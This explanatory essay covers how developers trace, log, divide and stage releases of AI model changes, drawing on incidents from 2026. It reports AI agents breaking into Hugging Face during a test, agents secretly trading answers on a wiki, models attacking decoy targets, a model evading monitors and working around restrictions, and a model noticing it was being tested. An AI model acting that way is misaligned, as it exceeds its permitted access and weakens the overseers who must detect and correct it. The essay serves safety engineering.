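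Between 10 and 13 July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

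Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on internal accounts. Staff traced it to a test run but did not yet connect it with the break-in. On 20 July they found credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the break-in. The two companies thus learned, ten days after the break-in began, that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

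The shared credential can't explain that whole delay, since OpenAI had removed it from new workloads before the break-in. Information also hadn't reached everyone in the company who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but that the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled the server failure in July. Better logs would have fixed that only if both groups had been searching the same ones.

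Individual credentials also identify an agent only when it uses its own. An agent that uses someone else's credential appears in the victim's log as that person. Developers therefore need a second record, made by their own network equipment, of every outgoing connection and the run that made it, whatever credential the agent presents.

### Tracing agents from a wiki's edit history

In the summer of 2026, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective had to trace AI agents without any of these records. The agents had been swapping answers to timed web-search tasks on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the decade before the agents began using it. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting the pages, but the wiki's edit history still held the deleted text. The researchers used that history to rebuild about 17,000 posts under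 more than 3,700 names (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes several clues researchers had to who was running the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses, but Azure has many customers. The timing was stronger evidence. The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found the activity and shut it down.

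The researchers published on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, saying it had treated such behaviour as a research question and not a security incident. This confirmed which company was responsible, but the wiki's history contains no configuration identifiers, so outsiders still could not tell from it which model or settings had produced a given post.

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search other sites for the odd names and repeated phrases in the published data. A volunteer group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are small, and many have not been independently confirmed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers could read the posts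 on most of the new sites but could not tell who was running the agents.

A signature on each request would have helped the wiki's moderator in June. OpenAI already signs the web requests made by ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025, and websites can check the signature. If the signed part also included a meaningless run number, a site owner could send that number to the developer, who could look up the run without telling the owner anything about the user. The DseWiki agents were being tested and were not supposed to post at all, so the developer's network equipment, not the agent, would have to add the signature. Traffic that bypassed that equipment would still be unsigned.

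### How long to keep the records

A log detailed enough to trace an agent can also expose the person it was working for. One clue that volunteers followed was a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which recorded in full the tens of thousands of requests that agents had made for a single news page. The requests included the agents' queries for crime data and one user's access key, according to Fortune (2026).

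Exposure records are worth keeping for a long time because harms can surface late. Reporters were still documenting mental health crises among ChatGPT users in November 2025, seven months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A company that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost those from April by the end of May.

The argument against keeping these records is that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal trouble. Replacing names with numbers gives limited protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749, a woman in Georgia, from her searches.

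Stored conversations can also end up in court, a risk that a company avoids if it never keeps the text. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order largely stopped applying in September. In November the judge told OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

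Some business customers require a *zero data retention* contract, under which the provider does not store the text of requests or answers. This need not prevent tracing, because the provider can keep the request ID, time, customer and configuration identifier, none of which reveals what anyone wrote, while the customer keeps the text under its own rules. When a configuration turns out to be faulty, the provider sends the customer a list of affected request IDs and the customer looks up the conversations. The contract has to allow this explicitly, because some customers will read "zero" as covering the IDs too.

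Providers also keep different kinds of data for different periods. Under the consumer policy that Anthropic announced in August 2025, it kept conversations for 30 days, or for up to five years if users agreed to let it train on them. If its safety filters flagged a conversation, it could keep the text for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. The scores reveal far less than the text, but investigators can still use them to count how often each kind of problem occurred under each configuration.

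Pseudonyms can also expire. To make one, a server combines the account number with a secret key and hashes the result. If the hash used no key, anyone could hash every possible account number and look for matches. If the company destroys the key after, say, two years, it can still count how many people a configuration served, but it can no longer contact them. Changing the key every few months limits what a thief could piece together, but a long investigation may then count the same person more than once. European privacy law still treats pseudonymous records as personal data while someone can link them back to a person, so a user's deletion request can cover them too.

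Analysts can also work from summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which a model summarises each conversation without personal details, groups similar summaries, and discards groups that contain too few people. Staff see the remaining groups but not the conversations. This can reveal an unexpected pattern, but it doesn't produce a list of people to warn.

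In the invented case of the two medicines, the company used the text of the conversations to cut the list from 41,000 people to 1,900. Without the text, it could have written to all 41,000 and worried most of them for no reason, or written to nobody. Keeping the text for 30 days and the exposure records for two years would give a precise list for any fault found within a month, and a rough one for any fault found later in the two years.

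## Dividing users and servers into separate groups

Developers divide their users and servers into groups in advance so that they can compare configurations and limit how many people a faulty one reaches. A fair comparison needs *random groups*, whose members a computer picks by chance. These groups are alike on average, so a clear difference in harm between them probably comes from the configuration. To contain faults, developers mostly use *natural groups*, which already differ in some way. Examples are the company's staff, vetted customers, the people in one region or the users of one product.

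Staff are easy to separate from other users, because the company can reach all of them within the hour and they know how to report a fault. But they are a poor stand-in for the public, because few people use a chatbot as an AI company's engineers do, and staff may not even run the same software. During the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic's internal use did not reproduce the problems at first, and an internal-only message queuing experiment helped to hide the caching bug. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version instead of the one for testing new features. Its division by product worked better. The faults affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so Anthropic could almost immediately rule out the servers that run the models.

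A random 5% of users makes a good comparison group but often doesn't help contain harm, because it includes people in every country and on every server. The developer can return those people to the old configuration, but if the new one crashes servers, the other 95% lose service too. Random groups also don't help when the developer has to cut off one kind of user. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline, Fortune (2026) reported. A company that can't reliably tell foreign users from American ones can't cut off only the foreign ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It could identify them because Mythos 5 had only gone to vetted partners.

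A developer can get some of both benefits by drawing random samples inside a natural group, for example by giving a new configuration to half the users in one region.

### Assigning users with a hash

Engineers usually form random groups with a hash function, the same tool that produces a configuration identifier. The server joins the user's account number to a *salt*, a piece of text chosen for one experiment, and hashes the result. It then treats the digest as a number and divides it by 1,000. The remainder, from 0 to 999, is the user's *bucket*. The buckets in this table are invented.

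| Account | Bucket with the salt "short-answers" | Bucket with the salt "new-filter" |
|---|---|---|
| 5031 | 27 | 640 |
| 5032 | 884 | 13 |
| 5033 | 71 | 402 |

Suppose buckets 0 to 49 get a new prompt that asks for shorter answers, and buckets 50 to 99 are the comparison group. Account 5031 gets the new prompt, 5033 is in the comparison group and 5032 is in neither. No server has to store a list of assignments, because every server calculates the same bucket for a given account. If the developer later widens the release by adding buckets, the people who already have the new prompt keep it.

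Each user has to stay in one bucket throughout the experiment. If the server assigned people at random each day, half to each version, after a week just 1.6% of daily users would have seen only one version. A harm that builds up over many conversations would then appear equally in both groups. Guidance from Microsoft's experimentation team warns that websites often recognise users by cookies, and that people who clear them can land in the other version. Account numbers are more stable, but they don't cover people who use a chatbot without logging in, and someone with separate work and home accounts may get both versions.

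Each experiment needs its own salt. If every experiment had its own 2% of users, only 50 could run at once, as Xiong and colleagues calculate in a paper on the messaging app WeChat, which needs to run hundreds. Experiments therefore have to share users. If two experiments both take buckets 0 to 499 and use the same salt, the same half of users get both changes, and nobody can tell which one caused a rise in complaints. With different salts, about a quarter of users get both changes, a quarter get neither, a quarter get only the first, and a quarter get only the second. Google has long divided its users this way. O'Brien and Tang (2011), in *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure*, call the method orthogonal, meaning that a user's group in one experiment gives no information about their group in another.

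Xiong and colleagues warn that common hash functions such as MurmurHash don't make assignments in different experiments perfectly independent. A developer can check by counting the users who fall in the first half of both experiments. Among a million users, the count should be about 250,000, and chance will rarely move it by more than 1,300. A count of 255,000 would mean that the hash was not assigning users independently.

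Reusing a salt is also unfair, because if every experiment starts from bucket 0, the same people receive every untested change. If each experiment uses a new salt, and there are 20 experiments a year on 5% of users each, users receive one untested change a year on average and about 36% receive none.

Even with independent salts, harm caused by two changes together can go unnoticed, because very few users receive any particular pair. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. If two changes each go to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, only about 50,000 people get both. If the pair caused harm in one visit in 100,000 and each person visited once a week, there would be one harmful event every two weeks, too few for anyone to notice.

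Some changes, such as a new version of the servers' operating system, can't be divided by user. For these, Google Cloud describes experiments that change whole machines, together with everything running on them. A typical experiment uses 1% of Google's servers for the experiment and control groups.

### Server cells

Cloud companies also divide servers so that a failure stays in one place. Amazon Web Services' *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares this to the bulkheads that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. The operator replaces one large pool of servers with several *cells*, each a complete copy of the service that shares no stored data with the others. A *partition key*, such as the customer's ID, determines which cell handles a request, and a simple router sends it there. If a service has ten cells and one fails, 90% of requests are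 unaffected.

Dividing servers into cells doesn't have to require more machines, since an operator with 30 servers can regroup the ones it has. Cells also make testing easier. Each cell has a maximum size, so engineers can increase the load on one until it fails, a test that would be too expensive to run on the whole service. AWS recommends cells to limit the damage from "poison pill" requests, which crash whatever handles them, because a customer who sends one can bring down only one cell.

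Cells also confine many faults in AI systems, such as a wrong setting, a bad batch of chips or misconfigured servers like those that degraded Claude in 2025. They can confine a fault in the weights only if different cells run different snapshots of the model. If OpenAI had served the sycophantic GPT-4o from ten cells, all ten would have flattered people. A jailbreak, a message that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, isn't confined to one cell as a poison pill is, because it works on every cell that runs the same weights. Once somebody posts it online, people whose requests go to other cells can use it just as well.

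The router is another weak point. AWS wants it to be the "thinnest possible layer" that only finds the right cell, so that little in it can go wrong. ChatGPT's router does much more, because it decides which model should answer a message. If one such router sent messages to every cell, a mistake in its rules would affect all of them. A developer can avoid this by using the customer's ID to find the cell and choosing the model inside that cell.

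Assigning customers to cells by hashing their IDs also makes each cell's customers a roughly random group, so operators can compare cells. But the cells use different servers, so a slow network in one cell can look like the effect of a new configuration.

### Releases to vetted groups

AI companies have also used natural groups to restrict their strongest models. In May 2025 Google gave Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons for longer, to trusted testers first while it carried out more safety evaluations. In 2026 the main concern was cybersecurity, because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. On 5 February OpenAI announced a pilot alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

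On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small first group of 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools.

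OpenAI chose a much larger group, and on 14 April it began expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that automated identity checks should play a larger part in selecting users. A small group is easier to supervise, but it leaves out most of the people who need protection. In late June, however, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the US government's request. There were 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026), and the government approved them one by one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* calls this a short-term step that should not become the normal process.

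These groups often run different configurations, which can help investigators trace a fault. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the public uses, without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training. In OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, Sol completed 1.5% with its usual filters and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all of Sol's refusals therefore came from its training. If Blue customers report a fault in the model's answers, the public version probably has it too, whereas a fault reported only by Red customers may come from the extra training.

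Anthropic's groups also share weights. Fable 5.2 is open to the public and Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, but Anthropic describes them as "the same underlying model" with different safeguards. The restriction keeps dangerous abilities away from the public, but a fault in the weights would still reach both groups.

Anthropic has also tried giving people a model's results without access to the model. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code for security flaws and suggest repairs. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic reasons that someone who receives only a repair can't steer the model toward an attack. This limits misuse, but a faulty repair can still end up in the customer's software and stay there after Anthropic has replaced the model. A person therefore has to approve each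 repair first.

Releasing a model to a vetted group reveals little about how it treats everyone else. GPT-5.6's preview partners could tell OpenAI whether its safeguards blocked legitimate security work, but their use was unlikely to show how the model would answer a lonely teenager.

### What crosses the boundaries

Stored data is the most ordinary leak. Suppose a new configuration gives wrong advice and an employee pastes it into a shared document. A colleague in the comparison group then asks the old configuration to summarise that document, and the error turns up in both groups. If the new configuration causes d extra harmful events per 100,000 uses, and a further s × d reach the comparison group, analysts will measure only

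d(1 − s)

With d = 10 and s = 0.2, they will measure 8. To reduce this error, a developer can hash the employer's ID instead of the employee's, so that colleagues all get the same version. This leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the experiment has to include more people. Saved memories also carry over when a user moves from one configuration to another. If the system stores the configuration identifier with each memory, engineers can later find and delete the ones that a faulty version wrote.

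Shared tools can spread harm to every group at once. The package server that OpenAI's agents took down in July 2026 served many research workloads. If agents in an experiment overload a tool that the comparison group also uses, both groups fail, so the comparison shows no difference. Giving each group its own copy of the tool prevents this, while separate usage limits are only a partial safeguard.

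Agents can also get around a boundary. The agents on DseWiki swapped answers through a public website, so dividing the servers they ran on would not have separated them. OpenAI tested this tendency after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation those agents had been running, placed decoy targets in the surrounding security systems, and watched whether the models would attack the decoys instead of doing the tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI told the models to write attacks and left out the usual safeguards, so the 56% figure does not show how often this would happen in everyday use. However, the results do show that some configurations respect a boundary more reliably than others, so a developer should measure this before relying on the boundary.

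As a second barrier for Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop those that look unauthorised. This barrier also has gaps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

Faults spread between groups most slowly through training on past conversations. If a developer trains its next model on answers or ratings from one group, a fault in that group's configuration can reach everybody months later, as OpenAI's goblins did. A developer that stores the configuration identifier with each training example can leave out a faulty group's data, provided it finds the fault before training starts.

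### Many versions, and who gets them first

Every group with its own configuration adds work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three options available to customers by May 2026: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a separate, more permissive model. A company with three models, three access levels and four products has 36 combinations to check whenever it edits an instruction they all share. Anthropic's 100-word limit affected three Claude models, and the company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. Small groups also produce less data, so a rare harm takes longer to show up in each.

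OpenAI's own staff were the first to use GPT-6 Astra, and the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before they got access. Staff know that they are testing something and are paid for their time, while most people in a random 1% of users don't know they are in an experiment.

People resent waiting for a better version while others already have it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first in September 2026, with paying customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that users complained about the wait and Altman apologised. Access can also depend on payment. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open only to paying customers, which excludes volunteers who maintain widely used software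 on free accounts.

Protecting vulnerable people makes the choice harder. A developer that keeps under-18s out of the early groups spares them an untested change, but it then has no evidence of how the change affects them. It could wait until adults have used the new version without trouble, then give it to a small random sample of under-18s before the rest.

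## Releasing a change in stages

A developer that has divided its users into groups can give a change to one group first and wait before giving it to the rest. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, calls this canarying. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds before it affected people. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control.

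In Google's example, the new version of a web service fails on 20% of requests. Releasing it to everyone would make a fifth of all requests fail until engineers fixed it, while giving it 5% of the traffic would produce an overall error rate of 1%. Such a small rise is easy to miss among other errors, so the engineers have to chart the two versions separately. In an AI system, they can separate versions the same way, using the configuration identifier in each exposure record.

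Switching everyone over and comparing this week with last week is riskier. People use a service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday, and Google warns that time is one of the biggest causes of change in any measurement.

### The stages in order

Suppose a chatbot handles one billion messages a day, and a new version causes harm in one more message per 100,000 than the old version did. By the harm formula given earlier, a full release causes 10,000 extra harms a day, or 30,000 if the developer takes three days to notice. A release to 1% of users causes 300 in the same three days. The table shows the faulty version moving through a hypothetical release schedule.

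| Stage | Share of traffic | Length | Extra harms in this stage | Total by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 0% | 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| Canary | 1% | 3 days | 300 | 300 |
| First widening | 10% | 2 days | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Second widening | 50% | 1 day | 5,000 | 7,300 |
| Release with a retained control group | 99% | Open-ended | 9,900 a day | Keeps rising |

The comparison between 30,000 and 300 holds only if the developer notices the problem equally fast in both cases. The developer may well take longer with the canary, which produces only 100 extra harms a day. But the canary would have to run for 300 days to do as much harm as the full release did in three.

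In *shadow running*, which Google calls traffic teeing, the server sends a copy of each real request to the new version, but users see only the old version's answers. If the chatbot's developer copies 1% of messages for a day, the new version will write about 100 harmful answers that no user receives, and safety filters can score them all. Shadow running can't show how a conversation would have developed with the new version, because the user's next message responds to the old version's answer. It also takes extra computing power. It is harder to use with agents, because a shadow copy with working tools will send real emails or make real payments, and replacing those tools with fake ones changes the task.

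The *canary release* is the first stage in which users receive the new version's answers. Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the company's process in a guide it submitted to the US standards agency NIST (Amazon Web Services, 2021). A change goes first to "one box", a single server or the equivalent, which typically handles at most 10% of requests in its region. It then spreads through the regions in waves. The first wave goes to a quiet region to limit any damage, and the second to a busy one, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.

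*Bake time* is the minimum time a release must stay at one stage before moving to the next. Amazon's typical pipeline waits at least an hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after each later wave, so a change takes four or five business days to reach every region. A team can also require a minimum amount of traffic, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because problems may not show up in a release that is barely used.

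Those waits suit faults that crash or slow servers, but not faults in a model's behaviour. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy, and nearly everyone had the update by then. A staged rollout limits harm only if the early stages last longer than it takes to detect the fault.

A release must pass a check, called a *gate*, before it moves to the next stage. Amazon's gates are automatic. If an alarm goes off during a release, the system restores the previous version, often before the engineer on call has begun to investigate. The one-box stage has its own alarms, because a fault on one server may be too small to trigger those for the whole service. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared service that Google built to compare the new version with the old one. Depending on the result, the release can continue, be rolled back or wait for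 a person to review it.

Choosing what a gate measures is harder than automating it. Google advises using at most a dozen metrics, because overly strict thresholds stop good releases and frequent false alarms lead engineers to ignore the gate. A chatbot's gate needs to measure bad behaviour as well as errors and delays. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o served as a gate, but it measured whether users liked the answers, which they did.

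After the last widening, the developer can keep a small *retained control group* on the old version and compare its messages with everyone else's for weeks. In the example, 1% of users still send 10 million messages a day. This is the only stage designed to catch harms that develop slowly. Its drawbacks are that servers must keep two versions running and the people in the group go without improvements. The group's version should also be older than the change under suspicion. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, it restored a March version that was itself too flattering, so a control group still on a February version might have exposed the problem in both.

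Most of the evidence that canary releases work comes from the companies that use them. Google says that changes to software or settings trigger a majority of its incidents, so canary releases could catch many of them. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

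### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Two of the best-known software failures of recent years happened at companies that released code in stages but sent settings and data files everywhere at once.

CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that runs on its customers' computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released new sensor code first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files that listed new attack patterns for the sensor to look for were not released in stages.

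On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world because it required the sensor to read 21 input values and the sensor's code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the mismatch had gone unnoticed since February. In tests and in every earlier file, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The July file was the first to require it, and the sensor read past the end of its list, crashing Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking files was written to expect 21 inputs, so it approved the file.

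CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. If the company had sent it to 1% of those devices first, about 80,000 would have crashed, and the fault would have been obvious almost at once. Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online. CrowdStrike now releases these files to a small test group first and then to successive groups of customers, with a waiting period between stages.

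Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company released new software to employees first and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. Changes to settings and data, however, reached the whole network within seconds.

The first failure began at 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare uses a data file to tell bots from people. The file usually had about 60 entries, and the servers loading it allowed up to 200. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the fault to a change in database permissions that filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over the limit. The software failed when it tried to load the file, and websites showed error pages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal by 17:06.

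A half-finished staged rollout made this fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, and every five minutes the system rebuilt the file and sent it straight to every server. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network failed, recovered and failed again, so engineers first suspected an attack. Staging a change to one system doesn't help much if the next system sends the results everywhere at once.

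The bad file also did damage that an error counter would have missed. On Cloudflare's older software, it caused no error pages but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked real people.

The second failure came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change to protect its customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers found during the rollout that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off through the system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed in the older software for years because nobody had used the off switch on that kind of rule before. For 25 minutes, the failure affected customers with about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.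 The company had promised staged releases for settings after the November failure but hadn't finished building them.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most settings changes in stages, with health checks and automatic reversal. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Staging didn't force the company to release less often. One service went through its release process more than 50 times in seven days, reaching free customers first each time.

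In an AI product, the equivalents of these files are the system prompt, the filter thresholds and the router's rules. They are quick to change and seem less risky than new weights, so it is tempting to release changes to everyone at once.

### How AI labs stage releases now

AI labs choose which groups get a change first mainly based on who the users are. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can reach. Staff then use it under close monitoring, after it has been through alignment tests. Outside customers get access last, with further protections against misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model.

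The gates also differ from Amazon's because they depend partly on what a model can do. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This level required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards in place before release.

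A model's behaviour with staff and vetted specialists is weak evidence of how it will behave with ordinary users, so a developer can start the final stage by releasing the change to a small random share of them.

In 2026 OpenAI released, paused and re-released a model inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access and monitored what the model did. It sometimes worked around restrictions to reach its goal, in ways the pre-release tests hadn't covered. Checks on individual actions weren't enough, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

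OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and it built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user has looked at it. It then turned on the new safeguards and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

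The replay is useful but not strong evidence. OpenAI published no counts, and it acknowledges that a replay may not repeat the original behaviour, because the model's choices vary and engineers can't recreate the original conditions perfectly. If the model behaves well in a single replay, the fix may have worked or the model may have taken another path by chance. Running more replays helps distinguish the two. For example, if an unwanted action appears in 30% of replays without the fix, and the fix has no effect, ten clean replays in a row would happen only about 3% of the time.

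The episode also shows that an agent released to a small group of users can still affect people outside it. In one case the model posted its results on a public site, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people had already used the method in their own work. That did no obvious damage, but a leaked password could have.

Releasing in stages also limits harm only from systems that go through the stages. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test run, not in use by staff. A developer that starts counting exposure at the first release will miss what a capable agent can do during testing.

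### Harms that early stages miss

Some harms take weeks to develop. A user who comes to depend on a chatbot, or whose delusions it feeds, may show no sign of this in a three-day canary. Longer bake times help, but a company that updates its model every month can't wait three months each time. Google recommends running canaries one at a time because overlapping ones blur each other's results, and points out that a team releasing daily therefore can't run a canary for a week. The usual answer is to keep a control group on the old version, though this finds slow harms only after most users have been exposed. It mainly helps the company establish sooner whether the new version was responsible.

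For systems that process long jobs, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. An agent that works on a problem for a week therefore needs a canary of more than a week, or the developer will judge the agent on unfinished work.

Other faults appear only at full scale. A server may handle 1% of traffic but fail at 100%. Google notes that performance faults typically show only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour will probably miss them. A thousand agents visiting the same small website may overwhelm it where ten would not, and a jailbreak that one user in a million discovers will probably stay hidden until millions have tried. A developer can recreate some of these effects by giving the new version to everyone in one region or one large company, so that people and agents there encounter it as often as they would after a full release. Where only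 the worldwide total matters, smaller steps are the best protection. If the developer starts at 1% and doubles the share each time, the release reaches everyone in seven steps. As long as each step lasts long enough for someone to notice a problem, a fault that begins at a certain share will be found before the release has gone much beyond twice that share.

A model may behave well only while it can tell that it is being tested. During safety tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Such awareness weakens evaluations before release more than it weakens a canary, because a canary's messages come from ordinary users and look the same at 1% as at 100%. Shadow running shares this advantage for chat but mostly not for agents, because fake tools can reveal the test. The developer should keep words like "canary" out of the prompt. A model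 with web search could still read the announcement of its own launch, so monitoring has to continue after the last stage.

### Pressure to skip stages

Competition gives companies a reason to shorten the stages. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other leading labs on shared standards, with or without government support, and on international agreement about when development should slow or stop. If competitors kept to the same minimum bake times, none would fall behind the others by waiting. But these promises are voluntary, and the wording of the 2025 framework shows how one company could justify abandoning them.

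Ordinary staging delays companies less than the competition argument suggests, because they can overlap releases. At Amazon, as soon as one set of changes moves on from the first step, the next set enters it. Each change arrives a few days later, but the number of changes per month stays the same. Building the system is hardest on small firms. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that releasing settings in stages makes little sense for many of them, because the work slows down product development and nobody sees the benefits when it succeeds. A small firm also has fewer people to harm and too little traffic for a 1% canary to reveal much.

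Delaying an urgent fix also causes harm. Suppose the chatbot's current version causes harm in one message in 100,000 and the new version fixes the fault. The schedule in the table would leave all traffic on the harmful version for one day, 99% for three, 90% for two and 50% for one. That adds up to 62,700 harms that an immediate release would prevent. But engineers working under pressure are more likely to make mistakes, and Cloudflare's December outage came from a rushed change made alongside an urgent fix.

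In an emergency, the sensible compromise is to shorten the stages and keep the gates. Amazon reduces the bake time but still sends the change through every step. Its most senior engineers must review the change first, and the team holds back unrelated changes and watches the release as it happens. Microsoft similarly advises that if an emergency limits testing, the team should still run the checks as fast as it can alongside the release, and that the company should decide beforehand who may approve a faster release.

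*Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta gradually withdraws a type of input data from the models that rank its advertisements. Meta normally fades the input out by 1–2% a day, but by 5–10% a day for urgent changes, such as removing data for privacy reasons. Fading avoided 50–55% of the performance loss caused by removing an input all at once. Much of that gain came from continually retraining the models, which let them adapt as the input disappeared. Developers don't retrain a chatbot snapshot after release, so they can't expect the same gain.

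An emergency stage can be shorter when the likely faults would show up sooner. A fix that might crash servers needs only minutes at 1%, since Cloudflare's automated alerts picked up the December failure about three minutes after it began. A prompt edit that might change the model's advice on medicines needs longer, because somebody has to read the answers.

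## How many uses it takes to detect a rare harm

How long a stage should last depends on how rare the harm is and how many messages the stage covers. Suppose a new version of a chatbot causes a harm that no earlier version caused, in a share p of its messages. Each message is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n messages are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them does harm is

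1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

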